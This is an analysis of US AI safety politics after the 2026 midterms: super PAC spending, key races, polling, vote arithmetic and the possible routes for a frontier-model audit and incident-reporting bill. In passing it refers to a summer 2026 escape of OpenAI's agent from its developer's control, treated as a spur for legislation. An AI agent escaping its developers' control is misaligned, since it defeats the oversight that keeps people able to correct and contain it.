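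The table gives two totals for each network. The smaller covers spending for or against named candidates, which super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission. For Public First, it is the sum of the December 1 figures for its Democratic and Republican arms, from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The larger totals probably also include issue advertising and running costs. These totals and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

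| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for or against named candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | $63 million, by its own count |
| Largest single item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's better record mostly reflects its choice of candidates, many of whom had safe seats. Most of those it backed in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarized in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Both networks also focused mostly on the primaries. By late October they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in HR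 NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

The largest late expenditure was the $5.2 million that Leading the Future's network spent to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes her defeat as part of a voter revolt against the technology industry. But Democrats won all over the country that night, and Graham might have lost even without any AI money.

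Leading the Future's attack ads posed little threat in 2026 to sitting members of Congress who backed a safety bill. According to Citation Needed's figures, essentially all of the network's spending against candidates targeted Bores, who was not in Congress. A super PAC can also hurt a member by funding a rival, but the network mostly backed sitting members and favourites.

Opponents of regulation also had money spent against them. Public First's Democratic arm spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. His challenger, Manny Rutinel, made his own work on state AI laws central to his campaign and won. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, also won a House seat with Public First's help.

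### Alex Bores in New York

As a state assembly member, Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against him, more than 40% of all its spending on candidates, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). One early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

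Bores came second on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Lasher had cosponsored the same law and supports a moratorium on building data centers, but WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reported that the industry did not target him in the same way. Leading the Future therefore defeated a candidate and made it politically riskier to be a lead sponsor, but the seat's next occupant is not an obvious opponent of safety rules.

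It is hard to say whether the advertisements caused the defeat. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and came within a few thousand votes of winning because of the backlash. But Bores had far more outside money behind him than against him. Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, and a super PAC started by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen added $3.3 million. That support could explain his rise without any backlash. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, written early in the year, Leicht (2026) expected Bores to lose simply because the field was crowded, and noted that the super PAC attacking him would still get its "visible win".

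A visible win helps the networks if it deters other candidates. Molly White, a researcher who tracks political spending by technology companies, told NPR that one junior member would matter little to AI legislation and that the networks mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. If the message was to avoid safety bills, it did not deter every member, since the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Leading the Future also lost support because of the attack. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

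The super PAC network's choice of candidates suggests that it cared most about state laws. Shortly before California's June 2 primary, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that the network was supporting Jay Obernolte, who released the draft Great American AI Act two days after the primary. At the time, the industry knew Obernolte best for wanting to override state laws, so this support doesn't prove that Leading the Future would accept audits. It does suggest that a federal sponsor who offers the industry some preemption will attract less hostility than the author of a state law. Lori Trahan, who removed most of the preemption from her bill in November, has not yet faced an election with the new text.

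### Doug Fiefia in Utah

Fiefia, who had worked in sales at Google, entered the Utah House in 2025. The White House called his frontier safety bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, but he kept raising the subject. He ran for the state senate against the Republican incumbent, Dan McCay, and made an issue of super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. On the night Bores lost, Fiefia won his primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, Broadband Breakfast reported.

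Defying a Republican White House helped defeat Fiefia's bill but did not end his career. A single result like this can disprove the claim that no Republican can defy Trump on AI and win a primary, but it cannot measure how many votes the issue gained or lost him. If the quarrel with the White House lost him five percentage points, he would have won by 74.5 to 25.5 without it, and nobody could tell that from the actual result. McCay may also have been unpopular for reasons unrelated to AI.

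Another Utah primary that night gives a reason to doubt that public anger at the technology industry explains Fiefia's victory. Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator, challenged Representative Blake Moore and tried to make his position on a huge proposed data center the central issue. Moore did not oppose the project outright, and he won.

Fiefia plans to keep working on AI policy in the state senate, but to pass a similar bill there he would need the help of leaders who let the last one die. A congressional sponsor who angers a president may likewise keep the seat but be unable to pass anything.

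### The president, party leaders and committee chairs

Trump can hurt a Republican member of Congress more easily than he could hurt Fiefia, because he pays more attention to congressional primaries. In May 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, whom Trump had targeted, came third in his primary. Trump targeted Cassidy for reasons unrelated to AI, and he has not ended any member's career over AI safety. Still, a Republican thinking about the FRONTIER Act has to consider how a quarrel with Trump would hurt them on every other subject, including federal money for their state.

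For Democrats, a quarrel with Trump over AI is closer to a benefit than a risk. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Backing a bill is therefore politically riskier for Republicans, and a Senate bill will need their support.

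Nobody seems to have measured how much offending a committee chair hurts a member of Congress, since a chair who ignores a member's bill rarely gives the real reason. But chairs have a fairly clear incentive to punish members who bypass their committees. If a member tried to move AI legislation to a new select committee, or to attach an audit requirement to the defense bill without asking the committee responsible, the chair could respond by leaving that member's other bills off the agenda. The member could then lose bills on subjects like rural broadband or a local bridge, which constituents might notice more.

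### Public promises and later blame

Some of the members elected in November have promised more than any likely compromise would contain. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, proposes banning both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors. William Lawrence, a new House member also from Michigan, called for a pause in AI development. If the Senate negotiates a law that requires yearly audits and lets development continue, both will have to explain why they accepted it. They might reasonably say that audits are a first step, but a rival in their next primary could call it a retreat, and that risk would make them harder to bargain with.

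A law's sponsors also risk blame that other members avoid. If a licensed verifier approved a model that later helped someone attack a hospital network, reporters would ask who had designed the licensing system. Nobody would know if an audit had prevented such an attack. Congress might be blamed after a disaster for having passed no law, but that blame would be spread over 535 members. Sponsors can reduce their risk by requiring regular public reviews of the law, which would also let them correct it with less embarrassment.

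### What a sponsor can gain

The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members win votes by claiming credit for results and by taking popular positions. A politician can take a position without passing a law. Bores became nationally known while losing, and a senator who introduces a safety bill can talk about it on television that evening. Claiming credit is harder because passing a law takes many members, and voters may not learn which of them did the work.

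Polls suggest backing an AI safety bill is popular. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing "too fast", while 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Roughly 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 percent saying "too quickly" and 2 percent "too slowly", with 16 percent not sure. Anthropic announced Mythos and OpenAI's agent escaped between the two polls, yet the share worried about speed hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the AP-NORC results show almost nobody undecided, and excluding the undecided would raise Pew's figure to 75 percent. Still, the two polls show no sign that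 the summer's incidents caused a surge of new concern.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent of respondents, including majorities in both parties, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or "about the right amount". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, found that more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the country had to develop it faster than China. These views are closer to support for audits than for a ban.

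None of these questions covered what people would give up for safety rules, or whether they would vote against a member who opposed them. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 respondents trusted neither party on AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in the spring only 6 percent of senior congressional staff put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living.

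The November exit polls are weaker evidence against the staff's guess than they seem, because voters can name any number of major factors. Crowell & Moring cites one in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. In its own exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

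### Does anger about data centers help?

Accounts also differ on what the exit poll asked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes "AI data centers" as a major factor for over half of voters, while others say the question was about AI and data centers. A voter who answered yes may have been thinking of their electricity bill rather than AI safety.

Large majorities in the CBS poll, including most Republicans, opposed a data center in their own community, and voters in more than 40 places passed measures to restrict data centers. Earlier CBS polling found that the opposition came mainly from concern about the environment and local resources. Congress can respond to these complaints without mentioning model safety, as the House did in September when it passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, and city councils can respond without Congress. If members believe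 that they have dealt with AI by protecting electricity customers, anger over data centers could even take up time that a safety bill needs.

Opposition to data centers overlaps with concern about AI. Voters who expect AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data center, and politicians such as Lawrence campaigned against both data centers and fast AI development. The anger probably helps a safety bill most by making the industry's support embarrassing for candidates. According to NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who now works for a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. He has an interest in saying so, but the super PACs' retreat from contested races fits his account. A sponsor may therefore face fewer hostile ads but still not gain many votes for audits.

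### Bargaining in front of voters

Popularity can make a law harder to pass, because a party may gain more from the other side's refusal than from a compromise. *The Politics of Blame* (2001), by Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty, models how this happens. Congress offers the president a bill, and the president signs or vetoes it while voters watch. Congress and the president each know what the other wants. Voters know less about the president's views and learn about them from the outcome. Congress cares about voters' opinion as well as about the law.

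Suppose safety rules run from 0, meaning no federal duties, to 10, the strictest proposal. Present law is at 0 and Congress wants 8. The president prefers 2 and will sign anything up to 4, which is as far from 2 as present law is. Voters want 5. They know only that the president's preferred point is between 0 and 5, so their average guess is 2.5.

If Congress sends a bill at 4, the president signs it. Voters conclude that his preferred point is at least 2, and their average guess rises to 3.5. If Congress sends a bill at 6, he vetoes it. Voters conclude that his preferred point is below 3, and their average guess falls to 1.5, much further from what they want. Congress loses the law it could have had, but the president looks more extreme. In the full model, voters also allow for the possibility that Congress wanted a veto. Bargaining can still break down even though both sides know exactly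 which bill would pass. Groseclose and McCarty also found that presidents' approval tended to fall after they vetoed major bills.

A Senate majority leader could likewise call up a strict audit bill knowing that Republicans would filibuster it, then use the roll call in advertisements. In Leicht's view, one reason for Democrats to wait before the midterms was the incentive to keep AI alive as a campaign issue. He expected that incentive to weaken early in 2027 and return late that year, as candidates began preparing for the presidential primaries.

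Two things make the tactic less attractive for AI safety than the model suggests. First, voters already have a fairly clear idea of Trump's views, so a veto would teach them less. He also cannot run for president again, so the blame would have to reach other Republicans, such as Vice President JD Vance, whom Leicht thinks a veto could hurt in 2028. Second, voters would need to understand the vote. "He refused to keep AI under human control" is easy to put in an advertisement, but a dispute over who licenses verifiers is not.

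The clearest sign that sponsors want a bill to become law is that they show a draft privately to the few Republicans whose votes they need and change it before anyone has to take a public position. A senator who has already voted no, and seen that vote used in an advertisement, has a reason to keep voting no.

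## What could pass in 2027 and 2028, and by what route?

When the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold at least 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting the independents who sit with them. They reached 260 House seats on December 3, when a recount in Minnesota confirmed a win by just over 300 votes, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Louisiana will fill the last two seats in runoffs on December 12, and Republicans will probably win both.

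### The vote arithmetic

The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House under a special rule | 218 | None |
| Pass the House under suspension of the rules | 290 | 30 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

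The House is the easier chamber. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, could lose 42 Democratic votes and still pass a bill without any Republicans. Overriding a veto would take about one in six House Republicans, but one in four Senate Republicans.

Abolishing the filibuster would probably help few AI safety bills, because Trump could still veto them. If he vetoed a bill that had passed the Senate 56 to 44, its sponsors would need 11 Republican senators to override him, instead of the four needed to end a filibuster. The change would help only bills that Trump was willing to sign but that fewer than four Republican senators supported.

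Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences lower the number needed. If five Republicans stayed away, 64 votes would override a veto, and eight Republicans would be enough. A senator who wanted the law but feared Trump could help by missing the override vote.

Republicans who support a bill often won't defend it against Trump. In January 2026 the House tried to override his veto of a bill to help finish a water pipeline in Colorado, which Congress had passed without opposition. The override failed 248 to 177, with only 35 Republicans in favour. The same number of Republican votes would be enough in the new House, but it is easier for Republicans to defy Trump over a water pipeline in a Republican district than over regulating an industry he champions.

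Democrats may not agree either. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted a compromise and members who wanted sweeping rules. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that two days after the election, Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, endorsed a colleague's call to put a pause on advanced AI development on the party's first-day agenda. AP reported that Irreplaceable, a new advocacy group, is spending at least $1 million on a campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement.

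If five Democratic senators rejected a bill as too weak, its sponsors would need nine Republicans instead of four. The House Progressive Caucus has far more than 42 members, so it could defeat a bill that Republicans also opposed.

### What Trump has said about AI rules

On September 14 Trump dismissed calls for new rules and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). When he signed the accord with AI companies two weeks later, he praised their "tremendous self-policing" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

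Trump's tone changed after his party lost both chambers. The weekend after the election, he told CBS's *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails," and was open to working with Democrats on them. But he did not want regulations that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, as The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported. He did not say which guardrails he would accept, so the remark commits him to very little.

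Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, still thinks Trump can be persuaded on AI safety. "He changes his mind every day," Sanders told NPR (quoted in McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*). If so, a promise from Trump to sign a bill would also be unreliable, since a bill usually takes months to pass.

What Trump has already signed gives sponsors better reasons for hope. The accord's signers agreed that its steps might later become law, so he could present an audit requirement as his own idea. On December 3 he also signed the permitting law. At the ceremony he named its Democratic sponsors and said that "maybe the word bipartisan is the most important thing" (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). But he wanted that law, and he has never said he wants mandatory audits.

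His objection about China is the hardest to answer. Sponsors could point out that audits and incident reports would not stop a company from training or releasing a model. They could also add protections against Chinese theft of American models, which many Republicans would support anyway. A serious accident might change his position faster, but he could also respond with an executive order and tell Congress that no law was needed.

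### Who will set the agenda

Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on December 1, will control the Senate's schedule. In November, his spokeswoman told the Associated Press that he was working with the incoming committee chairs on an "ambitious AI agenda" and wanted comprehensive legislation, WFTV reported. This leaves the drafting to the chairs.

Maria Cantwell is the most important of them for AI safety. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists her as the expected chair of Senate Commerce. Her doubts helped slow the Senate's AI safety talks in September, and as chair she could block a bill herself from January. On October 7 she published her own six-part framework, which MeriTalk summarized. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. Government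 and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and independent auditors would verify that developers met the standards before releasing a model. Developers would have to report losses of control and failures of critical safeguards.

Requiring an audit before release comes close to the preclearance that Trump's June executive order rejected. Cantwell could avoid that dispute by accepting yearly audits instead, as in the FRONTIER Act. Her framework also covers human oversight of decisions about jobs, health care and credit, and proposes an emergency line to China modelled on the Cold War "red phone". The Senate could still refer the whole framework to her committee as a single bill, but other committee chairs would expect a say in it.

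House Democrats nominated Jeffries for Speaker by 251 votes to 11, and he spent much of the autumn urging Congress to regulate AI (Mesa 2026, *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*). A party committee recommends committee chairs, all House Democrats vote on them, and the House confirms the list when it convenes. The chair of Energy and Commerce, which handled the FRONTIER Act, will matter most. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the Science Committee, lists AI, quantum computing and fusion among her legislative priorities, but thought politics might make AI the hardest of the three (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*).

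Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran co-chair the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that its members plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. The caucus could help sponsors find the 30 House Republicans they would need to override a veto, but as an informal group it cannot mark up a bill or schedule a vote.

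### The dispute over a select committee

Some members want a select committee, a temporary panel that would handle AI across the usual committee boundaries. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed one in November and complained that a working group Schumer formed three years earlier had produced too little. He told Schumer that Democrats had a "two-year audition" to deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety.

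Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost his race against Schumer for leader, and Schumer has not stated his view. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Sanders, who is expected to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, did not endorse the idea. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a House panel.

The timing favours opponents of a select committee on AI. Party leaders are now deciding informally which select committees to create, and the House will put those decisions into the rules it adopts in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Incoming chairs can lobby against an AI panel until then, and Jeffries needs their support for the rest of his agenda. In the Senate, a resolution creating a select committee could face a filibuster.

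A compromise would probably produce a panel that can hold hearings but cannot approve bills. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming, but gave it no power over legislation to placate John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce, who objected to it. The climate bill of 2009 still had to go through Energy and Commerce, which approved it after House Democrats had replaced Dingell with Henry Waxman, a change that helped the bill more than the new committee did.

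A similar AI panel could question companies in public and train members and staff. But if it held hearings for a year before handing its findings to Energy and Commerce, it would use up most of the two-year Congress.

### What else will take up Congress's time

If the incentive to bargain fades when the presidential campaign begins in late 2027, an AI safety bill has perhaps nine useful months. If the Senate meets for 22 four-day weeks between February and July, the 16 session days that a contested bill could take would be nearly a fifth of that time.

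Congress will have to deal with spending bills first. Negotiators were discussing an extension of current funding into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). When that extension expired, the fight over money for the war in Iran would resume, just as committees were starting on AI. The next fiscal year begins on October 1, so another funding fight could take up September.

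Children's safety competes with AI safety for time more directly because the same two committees handle both. If the Kids Online Safety Act lapses in January, members who have spent four years on it will want to finish it before starting something new, and most of them already know how they would vote.

Congress may drop chip exports from its agenda if the three bills pass in this year's defense bill. If they don't, they will return with more support than a new AI safety bill, since lawmakers have already agreed on the text. The permitting law addressed some of the anger over data centers, but members have more bills waiting. Crowell & Moring mentions one from Senator Mark Warner that would make data centers disclose their energy and water use and meet efficiency standards to get tax benefits, and another that would charge them the full cost of the power infrastructure they need.

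Investigations will take up committee time but little floor time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks lawmakers' promises to investigate Nvidia, Google's dealings with schools, the surveillance companies that work for the Department of Homeland Security and much else. A committee chair can open an inquiry without the support of Senate Republicans or the president, and may get news coverage the same day. According to National Law Review, Democrats have signalled that their priorities are "affordability, accountability, and anticorruption", whereas Hickenlooper wanted AI safety as the third.

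But hearings could also help a safety bill. If a committee obtained OpenAI's records of the July escape, sponsors could show what the company knew and when. That would give them a stronger case for mandatory reports than they have now.

### One modest bill and its assumptions

One possible bill would impose two duties. Any company that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Those that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to undergo an annual audit by an independent auditor, who would send the findings to the company and the department at the same time. The bill would not create licensed verifiers, let officials order a model's withdrawal, or override state laws.

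Both duties have support outside the usual safety groups. In November the National Governors Association published principles for regulating AI, and the two Democrats and two Republicans leading its AI work called for independent audits of frontier models and reports of serious incidents, according to a summary quoted in Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants mandatory reports. The six companies in Trump's accord have already promised to hire auditors.

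The comparison below assumes that the filibuster survives, that Cantwell and the House chair want the bill, and that all 56 Democratic senators vote for it as written. It also assumes that Trump would sign a law he could describe as making his accord binding, but would veto any bill requiring permission to release a model. This last assumption is uncertain, and the stand-alone route depends on it most.

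| Route | Votes | Senate floor time | Likely change to the bill | Trump's signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow stand-alone bill | 60 senators, at least 4 of them Republicans | Up to 16 session days | Lower fines, more exemptions | Uncertain |
| Broad package | 60 senators, perhaps 14 of them Republicans | 16 session days or more | An override of state laws, weaker audits | Likely if it overrides enough state law |
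| Must-pass bill | Consent of four committee leaders, two of them Republicans | Almost none | Audits dropped or limited to Pentagon suppliers | Likely |
| Text kept ready for a crisis | Probably well over 60 senators | A few days | New emergency powers | Likely |
| State laws first | A majority in each state legislature | None | Different in each state | Not needed |

### A narrow stand-alone bill

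The best argument for passing the two duties in a bill of their own is that members would know what they were voting on. The committees would hold hearings, which would help defend the law if a developer later challenged it in court, and the sponsors would not owe favors to supporters of unrelated provisions.

Four Republican senators are obvious candidates to support the bill, but not all would be easy to win over. Josh Hawley has sponsored a stricter bill. John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated over safety rules in September, and Jim Banks wants developers to be able to share information about risks. But Thune leads the Senate's Republicans and can hardly break with Trump on a bill the president opposes, and Banks has not endorsed audits. Cruz would probably ask for limits on state laws, which this bill does not include.

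The main objection is that the bill offers its opponents nothing, since companies would take on new federal duties and still have to meet the state ones. Rand Paul, who blocked quick passage of the Kids Online Safety Act, could do the same here and make Schumer choose between AI safety and several weeks of other business. Sponsors might give up some of the fines to avoid that. The reporting duty would probably survive, since Congress has imposed a similar one on critical infrastructure companies. Audits would be more vulnerable, because opponents could say the accord already makes them unnecessary.

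If the bill did reach Trump, he could sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature. The last option would suit him if he wanted to avoid both responsibility for the rules and blame for blocking them.

### A broad package

The permitting law is the best evidence that a broad package could pass. It combined faster approvals, which Republicans wanted, with protections for electricity customers. It passed the House 249 to 176 with 46 Democrats in favour, and 15 Democrats voted for it in the Senate. An AI package could similarly pair the two safety duties with things Trump has already requested.

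The White House has made two offers that could form the core of such a deal. Its March framework asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate people about AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework, though constituents might then think the law did too little. According to Stan (2026), *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, the administration was negotiating in June to block state AI laws in exchange for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age checks and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorized digital copies of themselves.

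Neither offer included duties to prevent catastrophic risk, so negotiators could easily drop the audit requirement. Leicht gave a similar warning about safety clauses in other people's bills. Overriding state laws would also lose Democratic votes. If ten Democratic senators voted no because the package weakened their states' laws, it would need 14 Republican votes. Those Republicans might well vote yes if Trump supported the package, but they would then have more say over the safety provisions than Cantwell did.

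The permitting law is also a weaker precedent than its vote totals suggest. Most House Democrats opposed it, and Republican leaders brought it to the floor. Jeffries will have little reason to schedule an AI package that most of his members dislike. Because the law already protects electricity customers, an AI package can no longer attract votes by offering that protection.

### A must-pass bill

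Attaching the two duties to a must-pass bill would save the most floor time and make a veto politically harder for Trump. Congress took this route in 2022 for the critical infrastructure reporting duty. The next chances are the spending bill that may come due in March 2027 and the defense bills that Congress should finish in December 2027 and December 2028. The Federal Aviation Administration's authority also expires in September 2028. Cantwell's committee writes the Senate's version of the bill to renew it, so she could propose an addition without another chair's permission.

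The main objection is that the Democrats' large majorities help least on this route. An outside addition needs the agreement of four committee leaders, known as the "four corners", and two of them will be Republicans however many seats the Democrats hold. If Cruz becomes the senior Republican on Senate Commerce, he could stop the audit requirement by privately refusing to agree.

The White House gets another chance to influence the bill when negotiators reconcile the House and Senate versions. Eastland notes that it typically lobbies for final changes at that stage. Lobbying removed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and this year's chip bills are so hard to remove only because of a scandal at Nvidia.

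The most likely result for the modest bill is that Congress passes the reporting requirement but limits the audits to models the Pentagon buys. Sponsors could accept that and try to extend the audits in a later bill, which would have less to create because the Commerce Department would already have an office to receive reports.

### A text kept ready for a crisis

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, is the classic account of why timing matters. It draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s, and describes three largely independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and political events such as elections. A policy window opens when a problem or a political change gives advocates the chance to join all three, and it may close within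 months.

Kingdon found that advocates often had a solution before they had a problem for it to solve. Supporters of mass transit first presented it as an answer to traffic congestion, then to pollution, and then to the energy shortage. Advocates who start drafting after a disaster will usually be too late, because legislators need years to become familiar with a proposal, a process Kingdon called "softening up."

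The summer of 2026 fits Kingdon's account fairly well. The escape of OpenAI's agent gave Congress a problem, and the FRONTIER Act gave it a proposal, but Republican leaders did not want a vote before the election. The midterms have changed the politics. It is easier, however, to explain events with his account afterwards than to predict them, because one can attribute any failure to a missing stream.

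The best argument for waiting is that a crisis could produce votes that lobbying could not. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate, and much of it came from officials' existing proposals. The modest bill's reporting duty would suit almost any AI accident, but its audit duty would suit some crises less well. If a foreign government had stolen a model, for example, members would want better security.

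But a sponsor can't control when a crisis happens, and hoping for one is a poor reason to delay a law meant to prevent it. The pressure a crisis creates can also fade before Congress acts, as it did on gun control after the Newtown shooting. If the pressure lasted, members might replace the modest proposal with a much harsher bill, such as one that let the government shut down models without court review. A sponsor can reduce that risk by holding hearings and collecting cosponsors now, which the stand-alone route also requires.

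### State laws first

States can require audits and incident reports without approval from Trump or the Senate. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after November's gains. If several of those states adopted identical rules, that would address much of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws and give companies a stronger reason to accept a federal law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers, told AP that state activity was one reason she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

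The main objection comes partly from state politicians. The four governors would leave national risks from developing advanced AI to the federal government and have the states protect workers, consumers and children. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose safety bill the White House opposed, said at a debate on December 1 that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, Keith reported. A state office that received an incident report might also lack the classified information needed to judge it.

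State laws could become the model for a federal law, as OpenAI assumes with its "reverse federalism", or they could make a federal deal harder, as they did with privacy.

The Trump administration can also press other states to drop their bills, as it did in Utah. If Fiefia reintroduces his Utah bill as planned, the administration's response would help show what Trump meant by guardrails before Congress has written any.
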